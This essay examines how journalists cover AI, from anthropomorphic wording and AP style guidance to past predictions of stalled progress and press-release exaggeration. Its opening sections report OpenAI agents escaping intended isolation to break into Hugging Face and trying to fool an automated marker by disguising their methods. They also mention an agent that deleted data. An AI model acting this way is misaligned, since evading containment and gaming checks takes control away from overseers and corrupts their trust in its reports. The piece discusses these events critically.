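The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) had the headline "Have we lost control?" and the summary line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also wrote about the agents' motives. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the hardest 22%, which suggested "a high motivation to solve them". Fortune also gave a cause, which researchers call reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and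 error which behaviour earns a reward, and it sometimes learns to collect the reward in ways its trainers did not intend. Fortune's readers could therefore see what the agents were after and how training might have made them behave that way, while the phrase "a mind of its own" leaves the agents' aims unexplained.

The most widely shared account came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that three secret AI "civilizations" had risen in turn at OpenAI and that the last had taken over part of the company. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes the argument that followed within a day. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called Patel's summary "dangerously misleading" because it used human terms. The AI critic Gary Marcus agreed in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). He conceded that the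 piece was well written and compelling, but compared it to good food blended with excrement, an image he took from Douglas Hofstadter.

A writer can reject the word "rogue" and still think AI agents are dangerous. Seth accepted that the agents in the incident had done unexpectedly bad things, and he called for far better testing and containment. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) dismisses "rogue" as a clickbait word that hides important issues, but also reports, in the rest of its headline, that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down.

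*There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) argued that AI cannot take independent actions and that the word "rogue" lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility. A month later, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that the agents had not been cheating or hacking. Higgins wrote that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly, that they had followed a logical path to an outside server, and that journalists had uncritically accepted the industry's story about powerful machines.

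He is right that the containment was weak and that OpenAI was responsible for it, but his account leaves out evidence that was public by the end of August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and joined it anyway. If "independent" means without a person directing each step, these actions were independent. Calling the episode a software fault would therefore be a dismissal, just as "a mind of its own" is an overclaim.

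### The Associated Press draws a line

The Associated Press (AP) publishes a stylebook that many American newsrooms follow. On 23 September 2026 it posted on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." It told journalists to avoid language that gives the systems human characteristics.

AP's first guidance on covering AI, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, already gave this advice, warning against human characteristics and gendered pronouns. It also told reporters not to quote a company on the power of its technology without checking the claim. In May 2026 the Stylebook added an entry for "AI agent", which Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, summarises as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. The entry tells journalists to explain the specific use when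 they write the term. AP therefore accepts that a system can act autonomously and objects only to describing it as if it had a mind. This is consistent, since a thermostat also works without anyone directing it and has no mind.

*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected angry replies to the September post, several from people who work for AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make such confident claims about metaphysics. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He argued that people often use mental language non-literally, and that a style guide should distinguish this from literal use. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes systems that can solve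 Millennium Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics.

But solving a hard problem is proof of thinking only for people who define thinking by what a system achieves. AP seems to mean something more, perhaps awareness, but doesn't specify what in its post. Shevlin's objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on any theory of mind. Still, readers know that Optimus Prime is fictional and that the reviewer is describing a character. They don't have that context when they read a news report about a chatbot.

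Anika Collier Navaroli, the Columbia Journalism Review's advice columnist, sided with AP in October. Her column, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, compares the OpenAI agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi to play a game. The child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had "escaped containment". Navaroli thinks that when journalists borrow companies' human-like language, they help hide the flaws people built into the systems. She passes on AP's advice to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

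The comparison is a good argument against "rogue" and "superintelligence", but a weaker one for AP's ban on "want", because everyone would say the child wanted to play the game, and Navaroli herself credits the child with "a ton of motivation". She also calls companies' products "autocomplete machines", a label with the same weakness as "only predicts the next word".

Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing what people built a system to do, presenting its users as the ones who act, and avoiding metaphors about thought. They admit that the results can be longer and a little clunky. On their advice, "ChatGPT wrote his speech" might become "He used ChatGPT to produce his speech", which is barely longer and shows who is answerable for the text.

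The method is hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because an accurate sentence about it needs both the company and the agents. "OpenAI used agents to break into Hugging Face" makes the company the subject, but it is false, because nobody at OpenAI had decided on a break-in. "OpenAI ran agents without adequate containment, and they broke into Hugging Face" is accurate, but the agents are still the subject of "broke into."

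Critics also disagree about whom human-like wording helps. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy group EPIC, argue that it lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November 2026 column in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, worries that it exaggerates the threat from AI. It could do both, since people who find a product frightening may also think it too clever for anyone to have prevented its mistakes.

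### When "tried" is the accurate word

METR's investigators had more evidence about the agents than almost any reporter has. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and actions. There was so much text that they had AI agents do much of the reading, and they warn that the agents doing the reading were often unreliable.

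Their report is full of words that AP tells journalists to avoid. The agents "realized", were "interested in" and "believed" things. In one passage, the agents had worked out the answer that their test would accept, but many kept looking for ways to disguise how they had got it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents "(incorrectly) believed" that the automated marker would check their method. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check. It is hard to explain the agents' efforts briefly without a word like "believed".

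"Tried" is useful for the same reason. "The agents tried to fool the marker" means that they aimed at one result and took new steps when earlier ones failed. A reporter could instead write that the agents issued a series of commands that would have led the marker to record a pass, and issued different ones whenever the last did not work. That version is harder to read and adds no information. "Tried" doesn't suit a chatbot that gets a date wrong once, because there is no sign of an aim or a second attempt.

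The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of talking as part of what he called the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. Chess players do this when they play a computer, because nobody could predict its moves by tracing its circuits. They expect it to protect its queen because it "wants" to win. On Dennett's view, the description is justified if the predictions come true. Some philosophers treat belief as a matter of degree, so that a language model might have something like a belief without much of what a human belief involves. Neither position requires the system to be conscious.

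In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) applies the argument to the OpenAI agents and compares agents to large companies. People say that Amazon "wants" something without believing that the firm has feelings, and the description helps them predict what it will do. He thinks picturing the agents as human-like explains why some gave orders, others refused to cooperate, and some took risks that helped only the group. Someone who sees only a computer program would need a separate explanation for each behavior.

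That may be true, but it is easier to explain such behaviour afterwards than to predict it. If every agent had kept to its own task, people could have explained that in human terms too, as obedience. A fair test would compare predictions made in human terms before the next incident with predictions based only on how developers had trained the agents.

Even writers who accept mental verbs for AI have to choose them carefully. Some agents took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give other agents useful information. Goedecke writes that they were persuaded to "sacrifice themselves for the greater good", while METR's investigators more precisely call these "self-risking experiments". When an agent that had found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!", the investigators reported that agents "expressed great excitement". "Expressed" describes the text and leaves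 open whether the agents felt anything.

Reporters should also make clear where their evidence comes from. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked" after it had deleted the data. The OpenAI agents wrote much of their reasoning before they acted, and their actions often matched it. Their reasoning is therefore better evidence of what guided them, though a model's written reasoning can still leave out part of what led to its actions.

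### What does it mean to let AI decide?

A dispute about wording in November 2026 concerned people's plans for AI rather than anything a system had done. On the 25th Axios published "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". It reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta, whose companies compete with Anthropic, had both called for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

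Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI". He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The disagreement arises because people use "autonomy" to mean two things. A driverless car has a great deal of autonomy in the sense that it makes life-critical decisions every minute without a person directing it. But it decides only how to drive, under traffic laws that people wrote, and people can take it off the road. An AI that governed would also decide the rules, and people might not be able to overrule it or switch it off. The phrase "turning life-critical decisions over to AI" fits both, so a reader who sees it without an example cannot tell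 which the speaker meant.

The phrase "free will" makes the headline even harder to interpret. A passenger who lets a car drive has not lost the ability to choose, and neither has a patient who agrees to let a program set a drug dose. But people who hand over decisions can lose authority, meaning the power to make and reverse those decisions. A headline about human authority would have been less dramatic but closer to the subject of the dispute.

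Amodei's distinction clarifies his own position, but Axios had also reported what some of his employees believe, and they could think that AI should one day make society's decisions even though he does not. To report such views accurately, a journalist would need to ask each person which decisions they had in mind and who could overrule the AI.

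## When the press said AI had stalled, was it right?

Reporters were usually right that a particular AI product had disappointed people, but usually wrong to conclude that AI as a whole had stopped improving. Their record is mixed on the limits of particular methods. The critic Max Read told CJR in 2025 that some journalists doubt AI can do what companies say, while others doubt that anyone will make money from it. A person can hold either doubt without believing that progress has ended.

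Headlines often present one product's failure as proof that a technology has stopped improving. Suppose a hospital cancels a translation app because it garbles drug names. The cancellation is good evidence that the app disappointed its users. If engineers find that the fault persists however much text they train the app on, they have found a limit of its method. Finding out whether machine translation had stopped improving would require testing successive systems from several makers over some years.

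### The 1970s: missed promises and a real limit

By the early 1970s, some of AI researchers' forecasts were going badly. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

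Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI research. In his 1973 report, he saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but was scathing about the work meant to connect them, which included building general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers 30 options at each step faces 900 possible sequences after two steps and about 590 trillion after ten, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail completely on a slightly larger one. The argument reached the public that year in a televised BBC debate on whether the general-purpose robot was "a mirage".

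Lighthill was right about the missed promises and the programs of the time. British support for AI research shrank, and the government revived it only in 1983. American funders lost confidence too, sometimes despite good results. The Defense Department's research agency ended a speech recognition programme in 1976 although one of its systems, Harpy, had met the target of recognising about 1,000 words.

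The combinatorial explosion limited blind search, and researchers later found ways round it, as Deep Blue and AlphaGo showed. Language models instead learn from text, an approach hardly discussed in the 1973 debate. People who read the Lighthill report as a judgment of AI in 1973 were well informed, but they could not learn from it what a different method would do.

### Watson and the driverless car

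IBM's medical plans for Watson were easier for reporters to check. In 2013 IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that Watson would help doctors choose treatments. The centre spent about $62 million on the project. In 2017 University of Texas auditors reported that doctors were still not using the system to treat patients, but they were examining the centre's spending, not whether the program worked.

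The health news site STAT found better evidence on that point in 2018, when it published details of internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. Doctors had trained the program largely on invented patients instead of real records. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. The line about Watson's lost "grand visions", which Vicsek and colleagues counted as disappointment rhetoric, was therefore accurate. IEEE Spectrum's 2019 headline, "How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care", was also fair, because it limited its criticism to one company's product in one field.

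Claims about driverless cars were even easier to check, because executives had named dates. Tesla, Ford and General Motors all missed theirs. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and General Motors planned a driverless taxi service for 2019.

In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek went further with the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". The pessimism was understandable, since Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, that month. But Waymo had been carrying the public around Phoenix without a driver for two years, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid trips a week. Although the companies had been wrong about the dates, it was a mistake to infer that the cars would never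 arrive.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) explained such reversals with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example was GPS. The American military began launching the satellites in 1978 and nearly cancelled the project several times, yet GPS now helps synchronise the electricity grid. Brooks thought AI was being oversold again, but that its long-term effects would probably exceed expectations.

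The same essay shows how hard it is to turn a sound description into a forecast. Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, which was a reasonable description of 2017. He took it as a sign that AI was a long way from writing better AI systems than people could. He gave no date, so his forecast can't be proved wrong, but few of his readers would have expected OpenAI's researchers to be giving coding agents tasks that take several hours by 2026.

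### "Hitting a wall", November 2024

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before developers improve it through reinforcement learning. For years, developers had improved their models mainly by making pretraining bigger.

On 9 November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that staff who had tried Orion, OpenAI's next large model, found that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg followed with "OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI". Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had long championed larger models, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The reporting was solid, because insiders at competing companies described similar trouble.

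Commentators shortened the claim about pretraining to "AI has hit a wall". Reuters had explained that companies were turning to models that spend longer working on an answer. OpenAI had released the first of these, o1, that September, and in December it announced a stronger one, o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o3 with the older GPT-4o. Their pretraining results were about the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

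General progress may even have sped up at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed none. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the rate of progress roughly doubled, and notes that the change appeared first in OpenAI's models and only in late 2025 in Anthropic's.

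Outsiders could not check the narrower claim about pretraining until November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining alone. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how it works. Given the words "I really like", a model assigns some probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, taken over every word, is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction.

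Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A year at the old rate raised the probability the model gave to the correct next word by about 2%, and a year at the new rate would raise it by about 17%.

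The reporters of 2024 had therefore identified a real weakness. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the problem was temporary and specific to OpenAI. METR's analysis can't show whether progress slowed in late 2024, because it fits a single trend line to 2022 through 2025.

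The new rate also calls for caution because it rests on less than a year of data and on how well models predict OpenAI's own code. Raschka notes that developers' choice of how much code to include in training could affect such a score, and he would like to see the results plotted against computing power. Still, the results show that pretraining had not reached a permanent ceiling in 2024. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows loss falling at Anthropic too, and points out that the measure leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

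### What Apple's puzzles tested

In June 2025, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models that write out long working before they answer (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). They used four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, restacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

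Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks but began to fail at about eight. Giving the models the solution method did not help, and near the point of failure they wrote out less of their reasoning.

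The Guardian's headline began "Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems". The phrase "complete accuracy collapse" came from the researchers, but "complex problems" covers far more than the four puzzles they tested. Gary Marcus asked in his newsletter whether the paper was "a knockout blow" for language models. Shojaee and colleagues had encouraged such readings by suggesting that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they also warned that their puzzles were "a narrow slice" of reasoning.

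A score can collapse suddenly even if ability does not. A player who gets each move right 99% of the time would finish the 31-move puzzle 73% of the time but the 255-move one only 8% of the time, because one wrong move spoils the whole answer.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out a clear mistake in Apple's study. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve an impossible puzzle. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves, and nearly all the answers were correct.

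Lawsen's reply goes too far, however. He blames limits on the length of an answer, but by his own estimate of ten tokens (chunks of text) per move, eight disks need about 2,600 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. He suggests that the models chose to stop early, but Apple's researchers also recorded wrong moves. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so a model may have memorized it. Lawsen also ran too few trials for firm statistics. Another team reran both tests for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Its models still had trouble at about eight disks, but they easily solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable.

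The Apple study therefore gave good evidence that the models of early 2025 made mistakes when they had to write out hundreds of exact steps without help. It could not show how those models would do on other kinds of problem, or how later models would do on the same puzzles. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score. Those problems also need long arguments, but of a kind the puzzles did not test.

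### August 2025: a flat launch and a famous 95%

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. The launch presentation included bar charts with the wrong proportions. A fault in the software that chose between versions of the model made it seem worse on the first day, and many users wanted the older GPT-4o back. Within a week, the New Yorker published an essay titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

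People had expected a leap from GPT-5, and their complaints about the launch were fair, but they were weak evidence about the trend. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, about half as long again as the 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released four months earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that time horizons have doubled a little less than twice a year over the long run. That is also a rise of about half in four months, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend.

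In the same month, Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, published *The GenAI Divide*, which became known as the study showing that 95% of AI pilots fail. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the study drew on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, 52 interviews with people from different organisations, and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, all between January and June 2025. Fortune (2025), one of the first outlets to cover the study, instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

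It was also unclear what the 95% was a percentage of. The researchers wrote that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value". RCPmag's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) turned this into 1 in 20 investments in its headline and 95% of businesses in its first sentence, while Fortune wrote of pilots that brought rapid revenue growth. These versions count different things and define success differently. Elsewhere in the study, 60% of organisations had looked at specialised AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use, which implies that one pilot in four succeeded.

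The sample was too small and too loosely chosen to give a precise percentage. Five per cent of 52 organisations is fewer than three. People who answer surveys at business conferences do not represent a random sample of companies, and a pilot that began in early 2025 had little time to affect the accounts by June. The study could still show that many managers did not yet see measurable profits. BigDATAwire reported that even critics who found the method weak recognised this pattern.

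The study could not show that the models lacked ability, and the researchers did not claim it did. They blamed tools that did not fit into people's work or could not remember and adapt. NANDA develops systems of agents that learn, so this diagnosis suited its work, though that does not make it wrong.

On 19 August Nvidia's shares fell by about 3.5% and those of the software company Palantir by about 9%. According to an essay in Fortune (2025) two days later, traders had read the study as an indictment of AI as a whole. They had also misread Sam Altman's remarks about overexcited investors, which were not about the public companies whose shares they were selling.

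The claim that AI is a bubble is about prices, so it can be true while the technology improves. Railway shares crashed in Britain in the 1840s, but the trains kept running. Healthy companies don't disprove a bubble either. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a widely quoted critic, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, so Zitron was wrong about Meta. But most of Meta's money comes from advertising, so this growth doesn't show whether spending on AI is profitable.

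### What 2026 settled

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later using several proof-checking programs. In September, OpenAI had solved another major problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

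A proof of that length makes it very hard to argue that language models can't be part of long, exact reasoning. It does not contradict Apple's measurements, because the puzzle-solving models had to write hundreds of moves without being told when one was wrong, whereas a Lean checker rejects a faulty step. People combined the models with a tool that made up for this weakness, just as earlier researchers had found ways round Lighthill's explosion. Headlines differed on who deserved the credit. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credited AI alone, Williams's headline credited the mathematician, and The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) was closest to what Alpöge had described.

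Progress on software was just as clear. Cotra estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12, though the plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that expert forecasters and the general public had expected too little progress, and that only the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

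Some doubts have survived. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also covered work that needs judgement. Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests.

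*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task length is 33 times what OpenAI sees in practice and 41 times what Google sees. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put real progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their own scenario of very fast progress, and later at about 75%. A reporter who wrote in 2026 that AI was advancing more slowly than its boldest forecasters expected, or that it was much weaker at messy work than on tests, would have been right.

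The older claim was also still circulating on 10 November, when Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relayed an expert panel's conclusions that scaling was hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". Twelve days later, OpenAI released the figures that showed its pretraining speeding up. Those figures have no bearing on the panel's point about money.

### Seven episodes and their outcomes

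| Episode | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighthill report, 1973 | Researchers had missed their promises, and blind search would not scale up | Right; later methods got round the limit |
| Watson in medicine, 2017–2022 | The product fell far short of IBM's promises | Right |
| Driverless cars, to 2022 | Companies had missed their deadlines | Right |
| | The cars were going nowhere | Wrong |
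| Larger models, November 2024 | Pretraining was yielding less | Partly right, for a time |
| | AI had hit a wall | Wrong |
| *The Illusion of Thinking*, June 2025 | Models fail at long lists of exact steps | Right for the models tested |
| | Reasoning collapses on complex problems in general | Wrong |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The launch disappointed | Right |
| | Progress was levelling off | Wrong |
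| MIT study, August 2025 | 95% of pilots fail | Unsupported as a figure |
| | AI is a bubble | Undecided |

These outcomes don't give an error rate for the press. People remember the seven episodes because somebody was embarrassingly wrong or unexpectedly right, and nobody compiles lists of sober articles that proved accurate. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, for example, collects only forecasts that failed or are still open. It also attributes the "three to eight years" forecast in Life magazine to Minsky, although he denied making it.

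Impressions of the coverage don't settle the question either. Hashim, in *The media reckons with AGI*, wrote in December 2024 that most journalists meet the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff". Four months later Read said that he did not think journalists had been underestimating AI, and that the most prominent technology columnists were plainly not sceptics. Neither had counted articles. Settling the question would require drawing a random sample of articles about AI's limits, including the dull ones, and checking each against what the systems could do at the time and what they did next.

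## Why do overclaims and dismissals get into print?

Several people handle a claim about AI before readers see it, and the person who writes a misleading headline often did not introduce the error. Many exaggerations start in press releases. Many dismissals start as accurate accounts of one failure, which later writers shorten. Critics of the press also blame journalists' taste for conflict, their lack of technical knowledge and the money that AI companies pay publishers, but the evidence for these explanations is weaker.

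### From laboratory to headline

A story about a new ability usually starts with a paper or a demonstration. The company or university then announces the result, sometimes after an embargoed briefing, in which chosen journalists see the material early and agree not to publish before a set time. A reporter writes the story, an editor usually writes the headline, and other outlets rewrite the story without going back to the paper. News of the made-up pharmacists' exam, in which a language model got 150 of 180 questions right, could spread this way.

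| Stage | What readers of that stage learn | What has dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | The model passed, but got 12 of 20 dosage sums wrong; researchers pasted in every question | Nothing yet, though the team tested only a written exam |
| Announcement | The model scored 83% on the pharmacists' exam | The dosage errors and the researchers' help |
| Embargoed briefing | A team member expects such models to check most prescriptions within five years | The views of anyone outside the team |
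| Report | An AI has passed the exam, and experts expect it to check prescriptions within five years | The fact that the "experts" are one of its makers |
| Headline | AI passes pharmacist exam and could soon check your prescriptions | The five years |
| Rewrite | AI set to replace pharmacists | The exam |

Exaggeration can begin in the research paper itself, before the press covers it. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) found that promotional adjectives became significantly more common between 1985 and 2020 in about 2.4 million abstracts of American biomedical papers.

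A New York Times feature of December 2019 about Bakpax, a program for marking homework, shows how a company's wording can pass into news reports. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, found the article's phrases "read students' handwriting" and "auto-grade" on an archived copy of the company's website. The Times also wrote that the program "teaches itself how to score", although the program compared pupils' answers with correct ones that people had entered. This wording made the program seem more independent than it was.

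Rewriting distorts a story further because each writer works from the last version, as happened with the story of Facebook's bots. Bad news about AI is distorted in the same way. The four puzzles in Apple's study became "complex problems" in the Guardian's headline.

### Exaggeration that starts in the press release

The best measurements of this process concern health news, not AI. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and 668 related news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went further than the research paper did, for example by giving readers more direct advice, claiming causation when the study had found only a correlation, or applying a result from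 animals or cells to people.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, when the release exaggerated | News stories with it, when the release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers also expressed these gaps as odds, the number of stories that exaggerated for each one that did not. For causal claims, the odds were about 4.3 when the release exaggerated and 0.2 when it did not, a ratio of roughly 20. The ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for claims about people, though the last figure comes from only 115 stories and could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 211.

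Reporters added some exaggeration, as the last column shows, but most of it was already in the press releases. The universities seem to have gained little from exaggerating. Newspapers picked up 57% of the releases that exaggerated a causal claim and 50% of those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study can't prove that the releases misled the reporters, since an exciting result may tempt a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. The pattern has mostly held up, though. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work with releases from 2014 and 2015 and found almost the same gap for causal claims (82% against 16%) and a large one for animal research (72% against 9%). The link for advice disappeared. They suspect that exaggerated advice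 is hard to define, because a press officer who reminds readers not to eat too much chocolate would count as exaggerating. They also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so exaggeration may win extra attention after all.

Applying results from mice to people is like treating an AI system's exam score as a measure of how well it can do a job. But the Cardiff team had a peer-reviewed paper to compare each story with. An AI company often writes the paper, the announcement and the advertisements, and sometimes publishes no paper. It has more to gain from exaggeration than a university does, and reporters have less to check its claims against, although they can often try the product themselves. Nobody appears to have applied the Cardiff method to AI announcements, so these percentages are not estimates for AI news.

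### Sources, expertise and surprise

Reliance on company sources is the best-documented explanation, because several teams have counted who gets quoted. Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* quotes the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, who thinks reporters tend to repeat what a model's makers tell them and end up as "a PR machine". Relying on company sources can also produce a dismissal. The reports behind "AI has hit a wall" in November 2024 came from company insiders, and commentators then exaggerated them.

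Lack of technical knowledge is a plausible cause, and Kapoor and Narayanan give examples. The Bakpax article cited a study as evidence for machine learning, but the study never mentioned machine learning. Bloomberg reported that a crime-forecasting program had "90% accuracy" without any details to help readers interpret the figure. If crimes happen on one street in ten, a program that always forecasts no crime is also 90% accurate.

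Claims are harder still to challenge in live interviews. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, criticizes CNN's interview with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Asked how that might happen, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody pressed him on how a break-in would lead to extinction. Ball also saw no curiosity about how Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had arrived at his estimate of a 10% risk.

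Researchers share some of the blame for poor explanations. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) gives language-technology researchers advice on talking to reporters, on the grounds that they have had little support. It lists "unsustainable expectations" among the problems these researchers face. Examples of errors in news stories don't show that reporters' ignorance caused them. Testing that would require comparing specialist AI reporters with general ones, and specialists may make mistakes of their own because they depend more on companies for access.

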